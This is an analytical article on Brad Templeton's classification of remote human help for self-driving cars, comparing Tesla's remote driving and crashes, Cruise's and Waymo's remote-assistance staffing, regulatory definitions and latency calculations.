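# Brad Templeton on teleoperation and remote assistance for self-driving vehicles

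## Templeton's scale of remote human help

A robotaxi is a taxi meant to carry passengers with no human driver in it. Its onboard hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, steer, brake and accelerate. Robotaxi companies still employ people elsewhere, sometimes on another continent, to help the cars over a data network. Some drive a car from a desk with a steering wheel, some watch a car and can stop it, and others act only when a car sends them a question. Brad Templeton, who has written about self-driving cars since 2007, separates these jobs and argues that only some of them cast doubt on whether the car drives itself.

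Templeton, born near Toronto in 1960, is a software entrepreneur. He founded ClariNet, an early online newspaper business, and chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an internet civil liberties group, from 2000 to 2010. He now consults and lectures on self-driving cars, writes a column for the Forbes site and keeps a blog, Brad Ideas. He worked for Google's car project, which became the robotaxi company Waymo, though accounts of his role differ slightly. According to Robohub's *Brad Templeton*, a biography on a robotics news site, he was on the team for two years, while according to Foresight Institute's *Brad Templeton*, he advised it. In *Speaking on Robocars*, Templeton says he was on the early teams of Waymo and Starship, which makes delivery robots, and advised the chief executives of Cruise and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, on their founding. He lists no shareholdings there.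 These ties give him inside knowledge, but they are also a reason to check his judgments of Waymo and Cruise against those of outsiders.

### Why an empty car needs people

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and Templeton's chief critic on this subject, agrees with him that robotaxis will need remote human help for now. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman attributes the need to machine learning's weakness in "rare but high-consequence edge cases". He adds that even an acceptably safe robotaxi will sometimes be stranded mid-journey by a situation it cannot handle safely. It can then wait for somebody to drive out and retrieve it, or request remote help.

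AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example of a car asking for help, from Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines sprayed on the road lead around it over the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The car detects the conflict and sends its camera and other sensor data to a person, who checks the data and replies that using the shoulder is acceptable. The car then follows the lines by itself.

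Templeton had described much the same arrangement around 2014, before anyone ran such a service. In *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, he imagined a helper who would study a detailed 3D image of the scene and plot a course, then watch delayed, low-resolution video while the car followed it. The car would still stop for any unexpected obstacle unless a human told it to ignore the obstacle. For really hard problems, the company would send someone in another vehicle. He argued that there is little financial incentive to build a car that never needs human help, because people can solve the rare problems more cheaply. His prediction has held up well. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven American companies, found that every operator relies on remote workers.

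### The instructor and the student

In June 2025 Templeton published a Forbes guide to the ways humans assist self-driving cars, "including giving them advice or remotely driving them", as he put it in the blog entry *Safety Drivers, Remote Diving [sic] And Assist The Long Tail Of Robotaxis*. Some months later, after Tesla had begun sending empty cars around Austin, Texas, he ranked the kinds of help in another blog entry, *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?* He compares the car there to a teenager learning to drive and the human helper to the instructor.

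The standard safety driver is like a driving instructor with a full set of controls. The driver watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake, and the driver's inputs override the car's. Only human reaction time delays the correction. Companies can put an immature system on public roads this way because the car does not have to handle anything alone.

A safety driver in the right-hand seat has only a brake and stays ready to grab the wheel. Templeton calls this a very common driving-school setup, and Tesla used a version of it when it launched its robotaxi service. The safety driver can brake about as quickly as from the driver's seat, but steering is awkward, so the car has to hold its course well enough to need only braking and an occasional grab of the wheel.

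A remote supervisor watches one vehicle all the time from outside it and, on seeing something bad, either starts driving it remotely or orders it into a safe state. Templeton calls the controls "sluggish" because of latency, the time it takes for pictures to reach the supervisor and commands to come back. The car must therefore be able to brake and pull over when told, and to handle on its own anything that happens too fast for a warning to reach it.

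A remote monitor watches just as carefully but can only brake to stop the car, and the braking may be delayed. Because nobody can steer the car out of trouble, it must handle the basics of driving by itself.

The remote adviser is like a driving instructor who sits reading in the back seat and may look up now and then. A student confused by a situation asks what to do and follows the instructor's answer. The answer comes at the speed of conversation, which is much too slow to prevent a collision, so the car has to handle anything urgent itself. It also has to recognise when it is confused. Koopman told AutoVision News that the safety problem would come from a car that fails to call for help when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it".

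The back-seat instructor analogy is too simple in one respect, because it leaves open how much the car defers to the human adviser. A student who always does as told will follow bad advice as well as good, whereas Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its driving system can use or reject what the human sends. The helper Templeton described in 2014 fell between these two, since the car would brake for an obstacle by default but a human could tell it not to. The more the car defers, the more an adviser's mistake can affect its driving.

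From the safety driver to the adviser on Templeton's scale, the human's control weakens step by step while the car does more of the work. The duty to notice danger, however, stays with the human up to and including the remote monitor, then passes to the car all at once. Koopman builds his own classification on this point in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, which lists six roles (operator, supervisor, decision-maker, incident responder, standby and maintainer) and separates the supervisor from the decision-maker by who must spot the problem. If the person must spot it, they are a supervisor, whether they have a replica steering wheel or only a "Big Red Button". If the automation must spot it and then send a request, the person is a decision-maker. Koopman therefore puts Templeton's remote supervisor and remote monitor in a single role, and his division is more useful for judging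 how much a car can do alone.

A person who watches one car full time costs about as much as a person who drives it. Templeton accepts that no company can make a business of that, but he sees full-time watching as a phase. In his view, taking the employee out of the car is the biggest step in building a self-driving vehicle, and a remote watcher with a kill switch makes that step "a slope to climb, rather than a cliff to jump over". He suspects that every company, including Waymo, watched its first empty cars remotely, though he says he knows this of only a few, such as Cruise. By late 2026 he had dropped that qualification, and *Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Is Probably Not Unsupervised* states that every project does it. The practice would be prudent and he is probably right, but the general claim is still an inference from a few known cases.

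### Why supervision asks more of the car than remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over the network. The German company Vay delivers empty cars to customers this way. The instructor analogy does not fit remote driving, because the student would not be driving. According to Templeton, the remote driver does all of the car's "strategic thinking", by which he means the judgment in driving, such as when to pull out and which gap to take. (Engineers reserve "strategic" for matters like the choice of destination.) The car needs only enough skill to operate briefly on its own, or to pull over, when communications fail.

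Templeton ranks remote supervision as harder than remote driving because a supervised car has to make its own decisions for the whole trip, and make them well enough that the supervisor rarely steps in. Remote driving shows that a company has a good data link and a competent fallback, whereas rare interventions by supervisors show a good deal about its software, provided the company publishes how often they happen.

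"Harder" here refers to engineering the car. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman thinks that supervising remotely is also harder for the human than remote driving, because people become complacent and react slowly after a long stretch with nothing to do. This problem gets worse as the car gets better. Templeton noticed the same effect in people in the driver's seat. In a 2016 post, *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful*, he observed that Tesla owners stopped supervising a system because it drove so well. He does not extend this worry to remote supervisors. If it applies to them, the middle of the scale is a problem, because supervisors there would stop paying attention while the car still needs them.

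Templeton requires that a car stay safe even if the network fails entirely, whether people are driving it remotely or only supervising it. In a critique from around 2014, he described how cars would map signal strength along with the geometry of the road and, when empty, avoid any road without a strong signal. Companies would pay for extra coverage on important roads. Signals usually fade before they vanish, so a car could detect that it was about to lose its connection.

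The safe state that the car should reach is called the minimal risk condition (Templeton writes "minimum risk condition"). The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Parking at the roadside is the usual example. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars seek such a condition if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. The senator's staff replied, fairly, that this assumes the car can get off the road without the worker's guidance.

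Another weakness of Templeton's definition is that it requires the car to stop but does not say where. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has pressed for years for the engineering definition to include a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached safety.

### The industry's two categories

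Most official descriptions of driving automation start from the vehicle levels defined by SAE, the American engineering society. At Level 2, the car controls both its steering and its speed, but a human must watch constantly and be ready to correct it immediately. At Level 4, the automated driving system does all the driving on a limited set of roads and in limited conditions, and brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself when it cannot continue.

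The levels give little guidance about remote staff. Templeton complained around 2014 that they did not capture the possible kinds of human supervision, and Koopman now says that a car's level has very little to do with how people are involved in running it. To fill this gap, the industry divides remote help into assistance and driving. AVSC (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations sent to a vehicle "without direct control of the vehicle". Remote driving means performing the driving task or the fallback from a distance. The fallback is the manoeuvre that brings a failing car to a safe stop. The industry says that remote assistants have no safety-critical duties, but Koopman disputes this.

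Templeton's adviser is clearly an assistant in this scheme, but his supervisor and monitor are harder to place. The consortium recognises remote monitoring as a separate function. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of European symposium slides based partly on the consortium's taxonomy, describes the work as watching the vehicle's state, identifying issues and responding promptly. That response could range from making a phone call to braking the car remotely. California DMV counts anyone who performs any part of the driving task in real time, including braking, as a remote driver, but it lets a remote assistant alert the car that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), goes further and counts any monitoring of the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving. These definitions apply to Templeton's terms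 as follows.

| Templeton | AVSC | California DMV | BSI | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Remote driving | Remote driver | Remote driving | Remote operation |
| Remote supervision | Remote monitoring; remote driving after a takeover | Remote driver after a takeover | Remote driving | Remote supervision |
| Remote monitoring | Remote monitoring | Remote assistant if the button requests a safe stop; remote driver if it works the brake | Remote driving | Remote supervision |
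| Remote advice | Remote assistance | Remote assistant | Remote assistance | Remote decision, or remote response if the car is stuck |

The four vocabularies match on the top row and almost match on the bottom one, but they differ in between. An employee with a stop button is a driver in the British vocabulary but may be an assistant in California, depending on how the button is wired. United Nations regulators have also had trouble defining terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to remove a passage stating that their working group could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and to explain instead that the two terms were never meant to differ.

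In an early critique, Templeton proposed calling a car "automatic" if it can run empty but requires a network connection, and "autonomous" if it can run empty without depending on one. These terms avoid the question of who holds which control. The test is stricter than the one he applies today, since a robotaxi that cannot keep up its service without remote advisers would be only automatic. Under California's legal test, an autonomous vehicle must be capable of operating without a person's physical control or monitoring. A company can still have someone monitor such a car out of caution, but an observer on the street cannot tell by looking at an empty car whether it needs that monitoring.

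## Vay and Tesla: driving or supervising a car from a distance

Templeton uses Vay as his example of remote driving. In Las Vegas, Vay employees use remote consoles to drive empty cars to customers. To people on the street, these cars look much like self-driving ones.

Passers-by sometimes mistake a remotely driven car for a self-driving one. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, in *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, collected questionnaires from 16 professional remote drivers at five unnamed companies and held four interviews. One driver told them that a pedestrian had made this mistake and jumped in front of the car to see whether it would stop, which it did.

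When the link drops, the car has to continue briefly or pull over by itself. The drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed thought their vehicles' emergency systems could handle a complete loss of the network, though a driver could feel "completely disempowered" until the link came back. They also wanted a backup mobile connection and a top speed that falls automatically as the signal worsens. Knowing the local streets helped too, because drivers then knew where coverage was poor.

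### The empty cars in Austin

In December 2025, people in Austin posted sightings of empty Tesla robotaxis, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, confirmed that nobody was in them. CleanTechnica published *Two Driverless Teslas Testing In Austin Caught On Camera* (2025) on 14 December. Templeton's article on the sightings is undated, but he treats them as news and 2026 as still to come, so he must have written it within days or weeks of them.

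Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised that nobody would be in the car. Templeton argues that Tesla had not taken the big step of driving unsupervised on general roads, which "dwarfs all the rest" of the work, including later taking members of the public wherever they want to go. He says a company does not really have a self-driving car until it has taken that step.

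The December sightings did not convince Templeton that Tesla's cars were driving unsupervised. "There is a way to do this without actually doing it," he writes. Somebody could be driving the car remotely, as at Vay, or watching it for the whole trip. He expected that Tesla had a full-time remote monitor with a kill switch. He considers the hard step complete only when this monitoring stops, and only Tesla knows when that happens.

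Templeton also saw "strong evidence" that Tesla could control its cars remotely as well as watch them. A photograph released in June 2025 shows the robotaxi team in its control room, with steering wheels on consoles in the background. The year before, Tesla advertised for software developers to build remote driving systems and remote controls for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

The photograph and the advertisements are good evidence that Tesla was building the means to drive cars remotely, but they do not show that anyone remotely drove or watched the empty cars in December. Templeton's only basis for thinking someone was watching them was his general suspicion about the first cars a company runs empty.

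### Trailing cars and a letter to the Senate

On 22 January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. Elluswamy wrote that this applied to "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). A rider's video soon showed that the change was smaller than it sounded, because the monitors had moved into chase cars that followed the robotaxis, according to Hurd (2026) in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*. Hurd does not report whether the monitors could stop a robotaxi from there or only attend to one that broke down.

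The chase cars, which appeared within about six weeks of Templeton's warning that an empty car may still have a human supervisor, confirm that warning. They do not confirm his guess that Tesla supervised its cars from remote consoles. They were also expensive, because each one added the cost of a second vehicle to that of the employee.

Senator Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff, and six answered that these staff do not drive. Aurora, for example, designed its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them from outside (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Only Tesla said that its staff may drive. In the company's letter of 26 March 2026, its policy director, Karen Steakley, describes remote driving as "the last resort", for rare cases in which every other kind of help has failed.

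A Tesla operator can first advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems or order a "nudge", a short, slow move forwards or backwards. If none of this works, the operator can take direct control once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Steakley gives a slightly stricter rule, that direct control can begin only from a standstill. Direct control is meant to let Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before the car accepts any command.

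Steakley's account of remote monitoring contradicts Templeton's suspicion, at least for March 2026. The operators monitor a queue of help requests and cannot connect to cars at will, because software assigns the connections. By her account, they give remote advice, drive remotely only when a car is stuck, and do not do the supervision that falls between those two on Templeton's scale. But Steakley describes only the remote operators, so the letter does not show what the people in the chase cars were doing, or how Tesla handled its first empty cars in December. She also calls the Austin service "fully autonomous" since June 2025, when Tesla still had an employee in the front seat, so Tesla's labels need to be checked against its practice.

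Tesla did not answer some of the senator's questions, saying that the answers would reveal trade secrets. The unanswered questions included how often remote staff step in, how long signals take to travel, and whether remote help had ever contributed to a crash. By then two Tesla robotaxis had crashed while remote operators were driving them.

### Crashes with a remote operator in control

American companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed.

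The first of the two remote-driving crashes happened in July 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car would not move forward and the safety monitor aboard asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove the car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, but both had a monitor aboard.

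Templeton thought that the consoles in the June photograph might already have been in use. The July crash shows that Tesla was driving robotaxis remotely a month later.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. During the recovery it went onto a grassy slope, and while trying to free it, the operator drove into what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Tesla entered a remote operator in the report's driver field for the first time.

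*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, puts the count at five by late November. In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. This matters for Templeton's question of whether the car drives itself, because a car that stops and needs help has failed to complete its trip but has not necessarily driven dangerously. Motorhead accepts that these crashes do not by themselves disqualify Tesla from Level 4. They are better evidence of the quality of the remote driving than of whether the car can drive itself.

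The crash reports do not show how often Tesla's remote driving goes wrong. Every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks, but crash reports would hardly include any other kind. Calculating a rate would require the number of uneventful rescues, which Tesla does not publish. Motorhead's comparison with Waymo and Zoox is limited in a similar way, because both companies say that they do not drive cars remotely. None of their more than 2,700 crash reports describes a remote operator driving at the time. The contrast reflects their choice to rule out this kind of accident, even though this sometimes means leaving a car where it is until somebody arrives.

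Tesla reported all five crashes with the automated system marked as "verified engaged", although a human was driving, and left the remote operator out of the driver field in two of them. Anyone who counts crashes from the data fields alone will attribute some of the operators' mistakes to the software.

### How far a car travels before a command arrives

Tesla's speed limits for remote driving make sense given the latency. Tesla has not published its own figures, but Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, gave the senator a range of 100 to 140 milliseconds. Waymo does not need the shortest possible delay because its staff only advise the cars, but its medians are a fair indication of what a working service gets from mobile networks.

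If a child steps off the kerb, the video has to reach the remote driver's screen, and the command to brake has to travel back to the car. If both directions take equally long, the round trip lasts about 0.3 seconds within the United States and 0.5 seconds from abroad. At 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres per second, the car travels 1.3 metres during the shorter delay and 2.2 metres during the longer one. The last column below gives the distance for a two-second interruption, chosen as an illustration.

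| Speed | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 8.9 m |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 7.8 m | 31.3 m |
| 40 mph | 5.4 m | 8.9 m | 35.8 m |

Human reaction time adds to this distance. If the person needs one second to see the danger and press the brake, a car at 40 mph covers another 17.9 metres, for a total of 23 to 27 metres before it begins to slow. A driver in the car would also need the 17.9 metres, so at the median, remote driving lengthens the distance before braking by about a third to a half. That is a serious handicap in city traffic, though a driver can partly offset it by going slower and leaving more room.

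An occasional long delay is more dangerous, because the driver cannot prepare for it. A median of 150 milliseconds means that half of all messages take longer, but it does not show how long the slowest ones take. Senator Markey had asked for the worst case as well as the average, and Waymo replied with medians. Suppose that one video frame in 10,000 arrives two seconds late. At 30 frames a second, a camera sends 10,000 frames in under six minutes, so this would happen about ten times an hour. At 40 mph, the car would travel 36 metres during each delay while the driver looked at an old picture. Real delays cluster where the signal is weak or the network is busy, so the interruptions would be fewer but longer.

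Experiments that Hardin and colleagues review support this concern. In one, the operator's workload rose sharply once total latency passed 150 milliseconds. Several others found that variation in the delay did the most harm, increasing workload, slowing tasks and making lane-keeping less accurate. These results are a strong reason for Templeton's rule that the car must stay safe when the network fails. An operator cannot brake for a hazard that has not yet appeared on the screen, so the onboard system has to brake during a long delay.

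Latency is a much smaller problem at 10 mph and not an obvious cause of the Tesla crashes. At 9 mph, a car travels two metres during a half-second round trip, which might matter beside a barricade, but the Houston car was moving at 2 mph and would have covered less than half a metre. The operator apparently did not know the stump was there. A low speed limit reduces the damage from such a mistake but does not help the operator see.

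### The people at the consoles

The remote drivers' accounts help explain such mistakes. They told Hardin and colleagues that a flat picture makes it hard to judge depth and speed and to make out small objects. They missed feeling acceleration and the resistance of the steering wheel. Some thought they had adapted to latency after one or two drives, others only after weeks or months, and one believed that the brain needs up to six months to be "fully re-programmed". They normally drove below 35 mph.

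Of the 16, 69% found remote driving more stressful than working as a safety driver in the car, and none found it less stressful. They preferred to drive for about an hour at a time. The sample is small, and the researchers measured opinions rather than driving performance. But the participants had done the job on public roads, whereas most earlier research had put novices in simulators or on closed courses.

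One driver could not imagine wanting to swap drivers during a trip, because getting one's bearings takes time. That delay matters for Templeton's remote supervisor, who may have to start driving in the middle of an emergency. Tesla's operators have an easier task because the car is already stopped or nearly stopped when they take over, but they too join a scene they have not been watching.

The remote drivers did not complain of boredom. Asked about feeling disengaged, one replied, "We don't have that sensation. Ever." Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, says in NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* that boredom is a central problem for people who only watch. This fits Koopman's view that supervising is harder on the human than driving. Feng also cites research in which remote operators monitored two vehicles very well but did significantly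 worse with four. A company could therefore halve its wage bill for supervisors by giving each one two cars, but it could not go much further without losing vigilance.

### Tesla's service in late 2026

Tesla announced unsupervised robotaxis across the Austin metropolitan area in June 2026, as RTTNews reported in *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*. Outsiders found this hard to verify. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) still wrote only that the cars appeared to be driving unsupervised, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

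Tesla's total mileage without a monitor in the car then rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 such miles in Austin alone. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) notes that this was slightly more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring, but that Tesla's best week nationwide came to 558,000 miles, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million.

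On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included miles with a supervisor aboard. It probably does, because Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million by the end of September, and nine more weeks at Tesla's best October pace would have added only about 5 million.

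Growth on this scale makes full-time watching harder to sustain. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 558,000 miles a week take about 28,000 hours to drive. Tesla's remote operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift at the console and work at most five days in a row. One watcher per moving car would therefore require about 740 people, or half as many if each watched two cars. A company of Tesla's size could afford that for a while, but, as Templeton argues, the cost would rise with every mile. Tesla told the senator that its two remote centres are in Austin and Palo Alto, but did not say how many people work there.

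Templeton's column on the Cybercab, the newest part of Tesla's fleet, calls it "probably not unsupervised". Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with the two-seat robotaxi, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months, but the count doesn't show whether anyone was watching or driving the cars remotely.

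The Cybercab's design makes remote driving more useful to Tesla. When a Model Y gets stuck, an employee or a police officer can get in and drive it out of the way. Nobody can do that in a Cybercab, so a remote operator may be the quickest way to clear the road. Tesla therefore has a reason to keep its steering-wheel consoles even if it has stopped watching every car. That makes their presence in the control room weaker evidence of supervision than it seemed in 2025.

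## Cruise and Waymo: cars that ask people for advice

Tesla keeps remote driving as a last resort, whereas Cruise and Waymo built their services around remote advice. Critics have accused both companies of exaggerating how much their cars drive themselves, starting with Cruise in November 2023.

### Help every few miles

A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. California withdrew the company's driverless permits, and Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road. The New York Times then reported that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied on Hacker News. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces his reply and Cruise's answers to CNBC.

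Vogt said the newspaper's mileage figure showed how often a car opened a session with a remote assistant. Cars did this before it was clear they needed help, and often resolved the problem before anyone looked at it. Many other sessions were quick requests for confirmation, and some took longer because the assistant had to guide the car through a tricky spot. He said people assisted the cars 2–4% of the time in total. Vogt believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Cruise told CNBC that a driverless car opened a session every four to five miles, that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

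In *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, Templeton concluded that a few requests for advice an hour are "not about safety" and do not hurt commercial viability, even though they seem bad.

The arithmetic supports his view of the business. If each car needs a person 2% of the time, one fully busy assistant can serve 50 cars, or 25 if the figure is 4%. Cruise's assistants had 15 to 20 cars each, so they were busy between 30% and 80% of the time. They needed some slack because requests arrive at random, and a queue keeps growing if the staff can only just handle the average load. Vogt said Cruise overstaffed on purpose to handle bursts, and he expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car.

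In a simple model, a larger fleet needs fewer assistants per car. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. In a fleet of 300, nine cars need help at once on average, with a standard deviation of about three. To cover a surge of three standard deviations, the company needs 18 assistants, or one for every 17 cars. In a fleet of 3,000, the average is 90 and the standard deviation about nine, so 118 assistants are enough, or one for every 25 cars. The assumption of independence fails when a single event, such as a power cut, makes many cars ask for help at the same time.

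If each assistant covers 15 to 20 cars and earns the same as a driver, remote help costs 5–7% as much as putting a driver in every car. Permanently keeping a staff of 1.5 people per car would have ruined the business, but few of those people can have been remote assistants.

Koopman partly agrees with Templeton on safety. He thinks Cruise's need for frequent help should not have caused a scandal, and warns that pressure to reduce requests can make cars less safe. In the October collision, the Cruise car did not wait for remote help before it moved again and dragged the woman trapped underneath it. Frequent requests are therefore poor evidence that a car is dangerous. Wrong answers do affect safety, however, because a car may act on them.

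### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, gives an example of a request in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026). Traffic cones narrow two lanes into one, but some have fallen over and others are out of line. The car has low confidence about which lane is open, so it slows down, pulls aside if it can, and sends a request.

Software passes the request to an available agent with the right certification, who looks at the car's camera and sensor data. Templeton says the car usually sends a menu of the moves it is considering, such as going ahead, turning left or turning round, and the agent picks one. The agent can also draw a path by placing waypoints on a map, and the car works out how to drive between them. In Miller's example, the agent replies that the right lane is closed and the left one is open. The car checks this against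 its own sensors. If the left lane looks clear, it goes ahead; otherwise, it asks again or stays where it is.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving and making decisions in the meantime, and most of the time it resolves the question before the answer arrives. It may send a request even when it could proceed confidently, as an extra check. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean or still occupied. After answering a request, the agent returns to a general pool and may next help a different car.

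The car can also postpone or reject the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, then goes when the road is clear.

This safeguard works when the car can detect what is wrong with the advice. But according to Templeton, an agent can also tell a car to drive over a rubbish bag it would otherwise avoid, or tell it when to go at a broken traffic light. If the car requests help because it cannot interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

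### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Templeton calls this ratio of about 40 to one "pretty impressive", but he points out that not all of the cars are in service at once. He estimates that about 2,000 are in service at peak times.

Waymo's cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week. With 70 agents on duty at all times, agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, about 1,190 cars would be moving at a typical moment.

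| Cars counted | Number | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 3,000 | 43 |
| In service at peak (Templeton's estimate) | 2,000 | 29 |
| Moving at a typical moment (at 20 mph) | 1,190 | 17 |

The last ratio is no better than Cruise's in 2023. It is approximate, because a lower average speed would raise it and the 70 agents include specialists who deal with collisions and the police. Still, much of the apparent gain over Cruise comes from counting parked cars.

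The staffing figures also don't show that Waymo's cars request help less often than Cruise's did. If they requested it every four to five miles, each agent would receive a request every 42 to 53 seconds. Seventy people could handle that, since the cars resolve most requests themselves and the rest typically take seconds.

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that requests for help per mile had fallen materially, but it treats the rate as a trade secret. It argues that the raw number is of little use for judging the driving system, because cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too. Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help.

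### The Senate hearing and the Philippine agents

Waymo's staffing became a political issue on 4 February 2026, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Hit the Road, Mac" (*Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told Markey under questioning that some of the people who advise its cars work in the Philippines. He insisted that they "provide guidance" and do not drive remotely, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable", a safety issue and a national security risk. Buddy Carter, another member of Congress, later asked the Transportation Department to investigate, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

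About half of Waymo's agents work in two Philippine cities, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. The Philippine agents work for contractors under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Waymo retrains all its agents every six months.

Templeton responded to the hearing in *Waymo Overseas Human Assist Wasn't Secret, But Is It Secure?* (2026). He was surprised that the press was shocked, since every known self-driving team uses remote assistants. Waymo had also described the practice in a public post in May 2024, writing that staff could influence the car's path (quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*). Templeton concedes that many people had not known the details, including where the assistants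 might be.

Markey's staff found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies that had remote assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of them lacked an American driving licence. They argue that a licence is the basic proof that someone knows the rules of the road. Templeton replies that most countries let foreigners drive on their home licences, and that a driving test is probably not a valuable way to certify remote assistants. He would rely on companies to train and test their own staff, and would consider outside certification if they did this badly or gave too little evidence of doing it well.

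Templeton is right that an ordinary driving test does not cover the skills a remote adviser needs. But by his own standard, Waymo should publish more evidence. It tracks how often agents answer correctly and how long they take, and it could report error rates separately for its American and Philippine centres. Readers could judge the risk better from those figures than from where an agent took a driving test.

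The senator's staff also object to the longer delay on signals from abroad. This is a weak argument against remote advice, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds. Distance matters more for accountability than for delay. Miller, who otherwise defends remote assistance, thinks oversight is harder across a border. An American court or regulator would have more trouble questioning a contractor's employee in the Philippines than one in Michigan. Markey's office announced in a press release that he would introduce legislation on the location and qualifications of remote operators, permissible latency and reporting.

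### Who else could answer the car

For Templeton, the important question about remote staff is security. Intruders can attack an operator's console whatever country it is in, and he thinks companies should assume that someone will eventually succeed. The damage they could do depends on what the console allows. Most sessions only let the agent choose from the car's menu, so an intruder could do little harm. The dangerous commands are those that take a car outside its normal limits, such as commands to ignore an obstacle, enter a lane that appears closed or pass what looks like a red light.

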